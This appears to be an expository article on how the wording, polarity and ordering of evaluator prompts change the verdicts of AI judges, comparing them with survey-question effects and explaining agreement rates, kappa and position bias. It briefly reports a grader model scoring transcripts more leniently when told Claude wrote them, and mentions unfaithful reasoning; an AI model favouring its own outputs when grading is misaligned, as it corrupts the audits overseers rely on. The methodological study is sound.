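# How the wording of an evaluation prompt changes what an AI judge measures

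## Evaluator prompts as survey questions

Language models now grade much of the text that other language models write. Researchers call a model used in this way a *judge*. It receives one or two texts and an instruction, called the *evaluator prompt*, and returns a verdict or a score. The prompt nearly always amounts to a question, such as whether an answer is correct, which reply is better, or whether a message breaks the rules. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer such questions differently when the wording, the order of the options or the scale changes. The same problem arises with judges, whose verdicts inform a growing number of decisions about AI systems.

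*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes two evaluator prompts for judging a chatbot's reply with a yes or no. One contains the question "Is the response understandable?" and the other "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" The researchers took one prompt from an existing test of dialogue quality and had a language model paraphrase it to produce the other.

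Suppose a judge answers yes to one prompt and no to the other about the same reply. The judge may be noisy, and would have changed its answer even if it had received the same prompt twice. Or the questions may differ in meaning. A patient reader can understand a paragraph of contract law without finding it easy, so both answers could be correct. More troublingly, the two prompts may mean the same thing, with the verdict depending on the wording anyway. A changed verdict, or *flip*, is consistent with all three explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

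### What a judge does and where its verdicts go

A judge can score a text by itself or choose between two. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for testing how judges respond to rewording, uses both formats. Its judges rate the coherence of a single summary from 1 to 5, for example, and pick the better of two responses. To give a score of 3, a judge needs a standard for what a 3 is, and if the prompt doesn't supply one, the judge has to rely on its training. The standard matters less when the judge chooses between two texts, since a strict or lenient reading of "coherent" affects both alike, but the order of the texts can then affect the answer.

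In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), an AI judge received a question, the correct answer and another model's answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched in meaning. Even for this simple task, the researchers adjusted the prompt's wording to suit the benchmark. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they told the judge to ignore all explanation, so that only the final answer counted.

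Developers also use verdicts as training rewards. A judge scores a model's answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards answers that score well. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from Meta, reports that rubrics often omit important criteria, run separate qualities together or count one quality several times, and that these faults make the rewards worse. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the trained models' scores. They did not vary the prompt's wording, so the result bears on prompts only indirectly, but it shows that an evaluator's peculiarities can carry over to the model trained with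 it.

Some verdicts block an output. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a judge that takes a written safety policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion about how the policy applies. OpenAI uses an internal version of this approach to stop unsafe images and videos in real time. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a set of policies already formatted as prompts. In such a system, the policy is the evaluator prompt, so editing a sentence of the policy, even just to tidy it, rewords the question put to the judge.

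Developers also use AI judges to support public statements about alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as they intend. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic calls the model a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, "as measured by our automated behavioral audit". According to the unofficial summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, in an earlier version of that audit one model probed the model under test and a separate judge scored its conduct on roughly 30 dimensions. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1, as a grader, is slightly more lenient towards transcripts when the prompt names Claude as their author.

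### How people answer a question

Survey researchers describe answering a question in four steps, which Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) set out for attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Respondents first interpret the question, which includes working out what issue it concerns. They then retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings. Next, they combine these into a judgement. Finally, they map that judgement onto one of the available answers, sometimes after editing it to fit what they said earlier or what sounds respectable.

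The form of a question can affect every step of answering it. Retrieval samples a person's beliefs and over-represents those that come to mind easily. A question about abortion as a means of birth control brings up different beliefs from a question about abortion when the mother's life is in danger. Judgement needs a standard of comparison, which earlier questions may supply by accident. Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that a person whose underlying attitude is perfectly stable can still give unreliable answers, because they have to put the answer together afresh each time.

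One of their experiments isolates the interpretation step by asking people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure piece of American legislation. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured the bill and 62.5% said they did not know. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured it and 55% did not know. Respondents had apparently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with another unfamiliar issue and explained it in the question. People use the surrounding questions to interpret an unfamiliar issue when the question itself doesn't explain it.

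All four steps take effort, and people try to limit it. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term *satisficing* to survey respondents who settle for a good enough answer when a better one would take more thought. In the mild form, they retrieve a little information and weigh it carelessly. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgement and look for an answer that will pass. The resulting habits are easy to recognise in survey data: respondents take the first acceptable option, agree with any statement in the question, or give everything on a list the same rating.

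### How much of this applies to a language model

An opinion survey measures the respondent, whereas an AI judge is used to measure a text, and the judge's opinion matters only as evidence about that text. The judge is therefore more like a hired coder applying a codebook than a member of the public giving a view. As a result, some survey findings transfer badly to judges. Findings on non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion to report), for example, apply more naturally to the humans whose preferences are used to check judges.

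Of the four steps, interpretation has one of the more plausible counterparts in an AI judge. Whatever happens inside the model, its output depends on the prompt's text, and a vague criterion leaves something to fill in. Subasic and colleagues maintain that their two questions have the same propositional content, but they use the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation to explain why a judge might respond to them differently. In ordinary conversation, people add words for a reason, so asking whether a reply is "clear *and easy*" to comprehend hints that its ease is in doubt, which may raise the standard for a yes. They did not measure the effect of those particular words.

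The idea of mapping a judgement onto the options also applies well to language models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models' answers to survey questions depend strongly on the order and labels of the options. It also notes that the probabilities a model assigns to the options at the first word of its answer often disagree with the answer it then writes, a mismatch peculiar to models. The same model and prompt can therefore give different verdicts depending on whether a researcher reads the probabilities or the text. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes mapping a separate task. A model first answers a survey question in free text, and a judge then assigns that text to one of the multiple-choice options or marks it unusable. On a sample of 200 assignments, the judge matched a human annotator 74% of the time, so this step alone can introduce considerable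 error.

Retrieval, as the survey model describes it, applies to AI judges mostly by analogy. The beliefs a person draws on vary from day to day with mood and recent events, whereas a deployed model's parameters normally stay the same between calls, and a judge of coherence has the whole text in its prompt. A judge of factual accuracy that works without a reference answer is closer to the human case, because the facts have to come from training and the wording may well affect which of them influence the output. Even there, the survey model's picture of someone searching through a store of considerations is a metaphor.

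The judgement step is harder to match to something an AI judge does. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and that text looks like weighing, but it may not be what produced the verdict. Unfaithful thinking is one of the faults Anthropic tests its own models for. A judge that returns a single word gives no reasoning to inspect. Survey respondents also edit their answers to look good, and *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) suggests that training on human approval may give models a comparable bias towards socially desirable answers. That is a reasonable guess, and a model could have this bias without feeling embarrassment.

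Satisficing is the survey concept that needs the most caution when applied to models, because people cut corners when thinking tires them, and models do not tire. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* says only that satisficing "might have an analog" in models that face computational constraints. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, takes the parallel further and tests it with three checks from survey practice. Li had three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then changed which label went with which option, reordered the options, and asked the reverse question (which of these is *not* the main contribution?). Between 5% and 25% of the classifications changed, with fewer changes in the larger models.

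Those models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The reverse question is also harder, with answers such as "new method or new theory", and some of the changes may reflect that difficulty. The output still resembles satisficing, since the label depended partly on features of the question that had nothing to do with the paper, but Li's results do not show that the models were reducing effort. Satisficing seems more useful as a list of patterns to look for in a judge's verdicts than as an explanation of them.

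### Reliability and validity

A question's *construct* is the quality it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness, coherence or harm. A measure has *reliability* if it gives consistent results when repeated and *validity* if it measures the intended construct. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction, reduces validity.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long worked on, and they adapt a four-level framework from social science. The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "understandable". The second is the systematised concept, the definition a researcher settles on, for example that an ordinary reader can tell what the reply means on one reading. The third is the indicator, the procedure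 that assigns scores, and the fourth is the scores themselves. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, places the judge at the indicator level. Its scores are valid when one can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the definition. By that standard, a judge can be valid only for a stated concept.

In practice, researchers often omit or change the definition of the quality being rated. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, traced how later studies changed the way "fluency" was defined and rated in SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to check judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at once and rated the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5. One later study gave its judge a new definition, covering spelling and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. Another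 kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a problem with speech. A third gave no definition and asked the judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10.

A judge can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system in which several AI agents work together. The study was meant to measure hallucination, defined as falsehoods that an agent asserts. But the judge's task was to detect any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents that reported a teammate's mistake as if they had repeated it. Better models did not help, as three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way. The error also did not average out, because such reports were more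 common under one of the conditions being compared.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that always gives the same verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is stable but useless. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits, such as a change of register, did not affect the right answer, while others, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population the claim covered, changed it. At comparable levels of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, which would pass a test of stability alone, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

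### Rewording the question and rewording the item

Chen and colleagues write a judge as a function J(x, c), where x is the *item*, the text being judged, and c is the criterion. (Survey researchers use "item" to mean a question in a questionnaire.) Chen and colleagues edited x and kept c fixed, whereas a test of wording rewords c and keeps x exactly the same.

One pair of prompts in *JudgeSense* asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", with the same statement inserted in both. If the verdicts differ, the statement can't be the cause. An edit to the item should sometimes change the verdict, depending on what it does to the construct, but a rewording that preserves the question never should. The test therefore depends on whether the two prompts really ask the same question.

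*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) concludes that the judge is the model and prompt together. Its evidence is thin, since it comes from only two prompts of equivalent meaning and ten questions. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both prompts on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. But the conclusion hardly depends on this evidence, because every verdict comes from a model given a particular prompt. A figure for how well "GPT-4o-mini" agrees with people is therefore a figure for GPT-4o-mini with the prompt that the researchers happened to use.

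### Agreement rate and kappa

Researchers usually validate a judge by checking that it agrees with humans on average, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge can pass this check even if its verdicts on individual items flip when the prompt is reworded. Suppose humans have labelled 100 items yes or no, and the judge matches them on 80 under wording A and on 80 under wording B. It may be wrong about the same 20 items both times, in which case the wording changed no verdicts. But if it is wrong about a different 20 under B, 40 of the 100 verdicts flipped even though agreement stayed at 80%. Subasic and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why their differently worded prompts matched human scores about equally well.

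Whether such flips do harm depends on how the verdicts are used. They may cancel out in a benchmark average, but they cannot when each verdict is used to reward a particular answer or block a particular message.

The direct measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items that get the same verdict both times. It requires no human labels, and it says nothing about correctness: a judge that is wrong about every item in the same way under both wordings scores a perfect 1. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. If a judge says yes to nearly everything, two wordings will agree on most items even if its rare noes fall at random. Cohen's *kappa* discounts this chance agreement:

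kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For yes/no verdicts, the agreement expected by chance is the product of the two wordings' shares of yes plus the product of their shares of no. For example, two wordings might disagree on 10 of 100 items, five in each direction.

| | Verdicts split evenly | 95% "yes" under each wording |
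|---|---|---|
| "Yes" under both wordings | 45 | 90 |
| "No" under both wordings | 45 | 0 |
| "Yes" under A, "no" under B | 5 | 5 |
| "No" under A, "yes" under B | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

With an even split between yes and no, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which most researchers would accept as good. With 95% yes, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is about −0.05.

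The gap between raw agreement and kappa tends to narrow when there are more options, because chance matches become rarer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the judge that sorted free-text answers into survey options agreed with its human annotator 74% of the time and had a kappa of 0.66, which implies chance agreement of only about 24%.

A kappa near zero on lopsided data does not prove that the judge is erratic, since five noes under each wording are very few to go on. But if "no" means that a message breaks a safety policy, the judge flagged five messages under each wording and none under both. Anyone using the verdicts would want to know this, and the raw 90% agreement hides it.

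## Wording the criterion: framing, polarity and definitions

Someone writing an evaluator prompt can usually name the same quality in several ways. To measure safety, they can ask whether a reply is safe, whether it is harmful, or whether the judge agrees that it contains nothing dangerous. Survey experiments on pairs of opposites give good reason to doubt that these wordings are interchangeable.

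### Forbidding and allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment, which randomly divided the sample in half and gave each half a different version of a question. One half heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?", and the other heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% answered no to "allow" but only 46% answered yes to "forbid". Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%. The two pairs of figures are consistent if about one person in six had no opinion and Frankovic's figures exclude those people.

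Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The difference was statistically significant in 97% of the samples, and the standardised effect was about three times as large as Rugg's. But these were convenience samples, and everyone was asked about speeches against democracy.

On other topics the effect does not always appear. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran forbid/allow experiments in the 1970s, and researchers in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand followed. Frankovic cites two examples from a large American survey in 1989. On marriages between black and white people, 19% said the law should forbid them and 32% said the law should not allow them. On a speech by an "admitted communist", the figures were 34% and 35%. A meta-analysis by the linguist Bregje Holleman found a large average effect, but it varied so much between studies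 that some would show the reverse.

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. On this account, the verb changes what people think about before they answer. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), looked instead at people who don't much care about the issue. Such people say no to both questions because they endorse neither a ban nor permission, so they count as opponents under "allow" and as tolerant under "forbid". Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

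Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, places the effect later, when people turn an attitude into an answer. People with similar attitudes to the speeches translate them differently into yes and no, depending on the verb. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes a related account, in which saying yes to "forbid" requires an extreme position and people want extra arguments before they do so. If that is right, the two questions measure the same attitude but differ in how strong it has to be before a person says yes. This kind of problem would be easier for anyone building a judge to manage, because defining the threshold for yes more clearly might fix it.

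### Acquiescence, framing and loaded words

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. When the psychologist Douglas Jackson reversed the statements in a questionnaire on authoritarianism, people who had agreed with the originals tended to agree with the reversals too. One explanation is politeness, since contradicting someone in conversation takes more justification than agreeing with them. Another is satisficing, in which a person looks for reasons the statement might be true and stops after finding one.

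Acquiescence pushes answers the opposite way from the forbid/allow effect, because an acquiescent person says yes to both versions of a question, whereas Rugg's respondents leaned towards no on both. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews evidence for each. In a 1974 study of statements about unit pricing in shops, people were more likely to agree that it had a benefit than to disagree that it had none, but only on seven of the twelve statements. A prompt writer therefore can't correct for polarity with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the effect is not known in advance.

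Kamoen and colleagues then ran twelve experiments of their own, which were unusually close to an AI judge's task because participants rated texts. About 200 people in each experiment read a text, such as a charity's magazine or a leaflet about organ donation, and rated it on up to thirteen qualities. Some saw a positive statement ("the text is personal"), some a negative one ("the text is impersonal"), and some a scale running from one word to the other. For five of the thirteen word pairs, people were more likely to disagree with the negative statement than to agree with the positive one. For example, they rated texts 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of roughly seven points, when asked how impersonal the texts were. "Simple/complicated" showed the effect, but "clear/unclear" and "easy/difficult" did not. Nothing obvious about the words would have predicted which pairs showed the effect,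 and its size also varied considerably between experiments.

Gain and loss framing describes the same outcome in different ways. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that no one would die, most chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes against a reference point set by the wording, and that they avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses. Klein and colleagues found the effect in 86% of their samples, at about half its original size.

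That explanation transfers poorly to a judge comparing two summaries, because the judge is not choosing between gambles. A related finding transfers better. People deciding which of two options to *reject* give more weight to the options' faults than people deciding which to *choose*. "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply is worse?" should get opposite answers, but a judge with the human pattern could name the same reply both times if it had both the more striking strengths and the more striking faults.

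A single loaded word can also change how people answer. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all religion should be allowed to speak in their community, and 65.8% said yes. When they asked whether the person should be allowed "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries and found the effect in five, including the United States. They argue that the word has this effect only where people value freedom especially highly. Translating an evaluator prompt could therefore change its results, since a word that is neutral in one language may imply approval in another.

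### The same experiments on language models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested several of these classic manipulations on nine models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and rewrote them in ways known to sway people. For instance, 176 question pairs tested acquiescence and 40 tested allow/forbid wording. Each model answered each question 50 times. As a control, the researchers also scrambled letters or added typos, which barely affect human answers.

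No model reproduced the human pattern across all the manipulations, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the misspellings. Models with further training on human preferences reacted less to the survey manipulations than the base models they came from, but more to the scrambled letters. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions of a model reacted significantly to the scrambling, the version with the extra training reacted more strongly.

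Some of the rewrites changed more than the verb. One allow/forbid pair asked whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and then whether it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". A model could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second, or hold some view in between, so a difference in the answers can't be attributed to the verb. The models are also several generations old, and the study did not ask them to grade texts. The study's control is more useful today than its results. If misspelling the prompt changes a judge's verdicts as much as replacing "allow" with "forbid" does, the meaning of "forbid" is probably not the reason.

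Wording still seems to matter for newer models, though the evidence is less clear-cut than in the survey literature. Li's reversed question about biomedical papers resembles a negated evaluator prompt, but it was also harder. The most detailed experiment on wording comes from business research.

### One prompt in five wordings

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gave a model two descriptions of a business and asked it, "as an investor in this startup", which was more likely to succeed. They then reworded the prompt in ways meant to keep its meaning. They restructured the clauses in one version, turned verbs into nouns in another (nominalisation, such as "success" for "succeed"), and replaced words with synonyms in a third.

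Restructuring the clauses changed the model's probability of picking a given description by between 8.4 and 28.1 percentage points, depending on which other wording the restructured version was compared with. Nominalisation changed the probability by 16.5 points from the original. Using synonyms changed it by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

All of these figures come from the same two business descriptions. The researchers ran each wording 20 times, so the 100 observations are 100 runs on a single item. The significance tests show that the larger shifts were probably not just variation between runs, but they can't show that restructured clauses would move verdicts on other descriptions, or move them in the same direction. Similarly, the synonym result shows only that one set of synonyms made little difference on one item.

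A shift in probability also doesn't always change which description the model usually chooses. If the model chooses the first description 90% of the time, a drop of 16.5 points leaves it the usual choice, but the same drop from 60% makes the second description the usual choice.

When Camuffo and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, the probability it gave to the first description ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. An average over 20 runs varies much less than a single run, so this variation doesn't account for the larger wording effects. But someone who tried each wording once could easily see a difference of 20 percentage points that the wording didn't cause.

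The researchers also tested prompts that lead the model. Adding that a famous investor or entrepreneur "backs this model" moved the result by 12 to 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer. This changes the information in the prompt as well as its wording, since a real investor might reasonably take a well-known backer as evidence. Replacing the investor's viewpoint with an environmental activist's had a far larger effect, moving the result by 69 points, although the question was still which business would succeed. On this evidence, a role line in an evaluator prompt, such as "you are a strict safety reviewer", is part of the criterion and needs the same care as the rest of it.

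### Surface, threshold and construct

Camuffo and colleagues also changed the question to ask which description was "a better idea" or which was "better written". The "better idea" version gave almost the same result as the original question about success. The "better written" version differed from both by 12 to 13 points, which the researchers treat as a sign of a badly specified construct. The difference could equally show that the model was distinguishing good writing from good prospects. These are different qualities, so a sound judge should sometimes answer the two questions differently.

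Studies of wording often mix together three kinds of change that call for different responses from a judge.

| Change to the prompt | Example | What a consistent judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | "Is this reply harmful?" becomes "Is the following reply harmful?" | Keep every verdict |
| Threshold | "harmful" becomes "clearly harmful" | Change some borderline verdicts, all in one direction |
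| Construct | "helpful" becomes "informative" | Change verdicts where the two qualities come apart, in either direction |

Suppose a judge answers "harmful" whenever its estimate of an item's severity, *s*, is above some threshold *t*. Adding "clearly" to the criterion raises *t*, so items with severity between the old and new thresholds change from "harmful" to "not harmful", and no item changes the other way. If "harmful" flags 30 messages out of 100 and "clearly harmful" flags 18, those 18 should all be among the 30. Changing the construct, for example from "informative" to "helpful", replaces *s* with a different quantity. A long, accurate answer to the wrong question is informative without being helpful, and a short "no, don't mix those" can be very helpful while conveying little. Some verdicts will therefore change from yes to no and others from no to yes, even if the total number of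 yeses stays the same.

The direction of the flips can help identify what a rewording did. Flips that nearly all go one way suggest the new wording moved the threshold, whatever its writer intended. The word "forbid" may have this effect on people, and Subasic and colleagues' "clear and easy to comprehend" prompt may have it on AI judges. Flips in both directions are harder to interpret, because a change of construct and random error both produce them. To tell these apart, the auditor has to run each prompt more than once and read the items whose verdicts changed.

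The size of a shift in the results is a poor guide to how much the criterion's meaning has changed. In Camuffo and colleagues' experiment, restructuring the prompt's clauses moved the result by up to 28 points, more than twice as far as asking about a different quality.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judges choose the better of two responses under three rubrics. The standard rubric asks for the better or correct response. The strict rubric makes any material factual error or material failure to follow instructions grounds for rejection. The third tells the judge to check the evidence before choosing. If both responses have a material flaw, the strict rubric rules out both, but the judge still has to pick one. A change of verdict in such a case may reflect this gap in the instructions more than an unstable judge.

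*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses conservative, neutral and permissive rules for deciding whether a response meets a criterion, and reports how often the verdict stays the same under all three. The paper calls this measure robustness, but even a perfect judge would score below 100% unless every item were clear-cut, because a response that barely meets the criterion should pass under the permissive rule and fail under the conservative one. The score therefore depends as much on how many borderline items the test contains as on the judge.

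### A harmlessness question in four forms

Suppose the construct is harmlessness and the items are a chatbot's replies to questions about household chemicals. A prompt writer could ask for the verdict in any of these forms:

- Positive: "Is this reply harmless?"
- Negative: "Is this reply harmful?"
- Agree/disagree: "This reply is harmless. Do you agree or disagree?"
- Forced choice: "Which statement is more accurate: this reply is harmless, or this reply is harmful?"

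In a set of 100 replies, 70 might be plainly harmless, 10 plainly harmful, and 20 somewhere in between, perhaps because they warn against mixing two products but give more detail than a warning needs.

A cautious judge tends to answer no for the 20 doubtful replies under both the positive and negative forms, since neither "harmless" nor "harmful" quite fits them. As a result, 30 replies fail under the positive form but only 10 under the negative. Changing one word triples the reported rate of harm, although the judge has treated every reply consistently. If an auditor recodes both sets of answers as pass or fail, they agree on 80 of the 100 replies, and kappa is only 0.41. Hippler and Schwarz explain the forbid/allow effect in the same way, with indifferent people in place of doubtful replies.

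The agree/disagree form encourages acquiescence. Given the statement "This reply is harmless", a judge that agrees when in doubt will pass the 20 doubtful replies, so 10 fail. If the statement is changed to "This reply is harmful", the same judge will agree that the doubtful replies are harmful, so 30 fail. An auditor can find out which habit a judge has by running both versions on the same replies and counting the contradictions. Replies judged neither harmless nor harmful suggest caution, while replies judged both suggest acquiescence.

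In surveys of people, the choice between agree/disagree and forced-choice questions can also affect comparisons between groups. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that for agree/disagree statements, the effect of the form varied with respondents' education, so researchers using different forms would draw different conclusions about how education relates to opinion. Something similar could happen when a developer uses a judge to compare two chatbots. If one produces more borderline replies, the size of its disadvantage will depend on the form of the question.

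Forced choice removes any bias toward answering yes or no, but the judge must still pass or fail the doubtful replies. The number that fail could be from 10 to 30, depending on where the judge draws the line and perhaps on which statement comes first. This form is not necessarily neutral. In the text-rating experiments, people gave the same answers on the two-ended scale as to the positive statement, so the results did not fall halfway between those for the positive and negative versions.

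Explicit negation ("Is this reply not harmful?") is best avoided. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, point out that in everyday speech "no" often agrees with a negated statement ("no, it isn't harmful"), whereas a survey counts it as disagreement. Hurried readers also miss the "not". In their own experiment, with more than 31,000 users of a Dutch voting guide, explicit negatives such as "cannot cut down" produced slightly more "no opinion" answers than the positive versions, while words with a negative meaning, such as "abolish", produced slightly fewer. These differences were tiny, so the ambiguous "no" is the better argument against explicit negation. A rubric line such as "The reply does not give medical advice", marked yes or no, is ambiguous in the same way. The labels "gives advice" and "gives no advice"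 avoid the problem because each is clear on its own.

A definition can settle how to judge the 20 doubtful replies, which none of the four forms does. Camuffo and colleagues argue that without a definition, a model falls back on surface features such as fluency. In the follow-up to the Monetary Control Bill experiment, an explanation in the question helped survey respondents too. For the chemical replies, the question might be "Does this reply give instructions that someone could follow to injure a person?", with a note that a warning counts as instructions only if it includes quantities or steps. This narrows the construct by excluding insults and bad medical advice, and some developers will find it too narrow. But it determines how most of the doubtful replies should be classified before the judge sees them, so the choice between "harmless" and "harmful" has less effect on the verdicts.

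## The order of answers, score options and criteria

The options in a forced-choice question, like the items in a list of scores or criteria, have to appear in some order. Survey researchers distinguish two effects of order. A response-order effect is a change in answers caused by rearranging the options within a question, while a question-order effect is caused by rearranging the questions. A judge that compares two answers or picks a score from a list could show a response-order effect, and a judge that rates several qualities together could show a question-order effect.

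### Order effects in surveys

People tend to favour the early options in a list they read and the late options in a list they hear. The usual explanation is attention. A reader considers the first option before any others compete for attention and, when satisficing, stops at the first acceptable one. A listener has little time to consider the first option before the interviewer reads the second, and only gets time to think after the last.

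*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* draws on 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys. Order effects mostly favoured the later option, and they were most common when the question was hard to understand, when the options were whole sentences or overlapped, and when many other questions had come before. However, Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, found only a slight tendency to favour the first option when the options were written. They also cite four questions read aloud in which the first option, if anything, gained about two percentage points.

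Question order has produced much larger effects. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) explains this by a norm of evenhandedness, under which people who have claimed a right for their own side feel bound to grant it to the other.

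Schuman and Presser found a smaller effect when they repeated the experiment in 1980. Their data, as Smith (1982) presents them in *Conditional Order Effects*, imply that about 57% accepted Russian reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. (These figures follow Smith's text, which the column headings in his table contradict.) Smith also split the answers about American reporters by what people said about Russian ones. Nearly everyone who would admit the Russians would also admit the Americans, in either order. Of those who refused the Russians, 40% admitted the Americans when the American question came first, but only 22% when it came second. The comparison is imperfect, because the order also affected who refused the Russians, but it suggests that the first question affects the second through the answer people give, not just by raising the topic.

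An earlier question can also make the answers to two questions differ more. Schuman and Presser found that support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was 12.6 points lower when the question followed one about a serious birth defect. More than thirty years later, Stark and colleagues found a drop of 10.2 points in one of their American samples. Wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason when compared with a birth defect, or people may assume that the second question excludes cases of birth defects. Smith notes that support fell just as much among people who opposed abortion even for birth defects, which is a problem for the second explanation because excluding those cases should not have changed their answers.

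Many experiments find no order effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 Germans about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order of the questions made no detectable difference. As with polarity, a fixed adjustment therefore won't correct for order.

### Which of two answers comes first

A judge has *position bias* if it favours an option because of its place in the prompt. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues showed that judges comparing two answers may favour the first or the second, and that swapping the answers and asking again reduces this bias. In 2025 Shi and colleagues argued that the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, but not on the difference in their length. Some evaluation software now guards against position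 bias by default. For instance, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives its judges each criterion's options in a shuffled order.

A simple model shows why close pairs suffer most. Suppose that a judge's impression of answer X exceeds its impression of answer Y by *d* points, and that whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of *b* points. With X first, the judge picks X if *d* + *b* is above zero. With Y first, it picks X only if *d* − *b* is above zero. The order changes the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. Here is what happens with a bonus of one point:

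| X's lead over Y (*d*) | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Recorded after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | X | X |
| 0.5 | X | Y | Tie |
| 0 | X | Y | Tie |
| −0.5 | X | Y | Tie |
| −3 | Y | Y | Y |

A test that pairs obviously good answers with obviously bad ones will therefore make a judge look free of position bias. The same judge could do badly at comparing two successive versions of a chatbot, because their answers are often about equally good.

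Swapping means sending each pair twice, once in each order, and recording a preference only if the judge names the same answer both times. In the table, this removes three false or unreliable verdicts but also hides two small, real differences. Probabilities preserve more information than verdicts. If the judge gives X an 80% chance of being better when X comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average of 55% still shows a slight lead for X.

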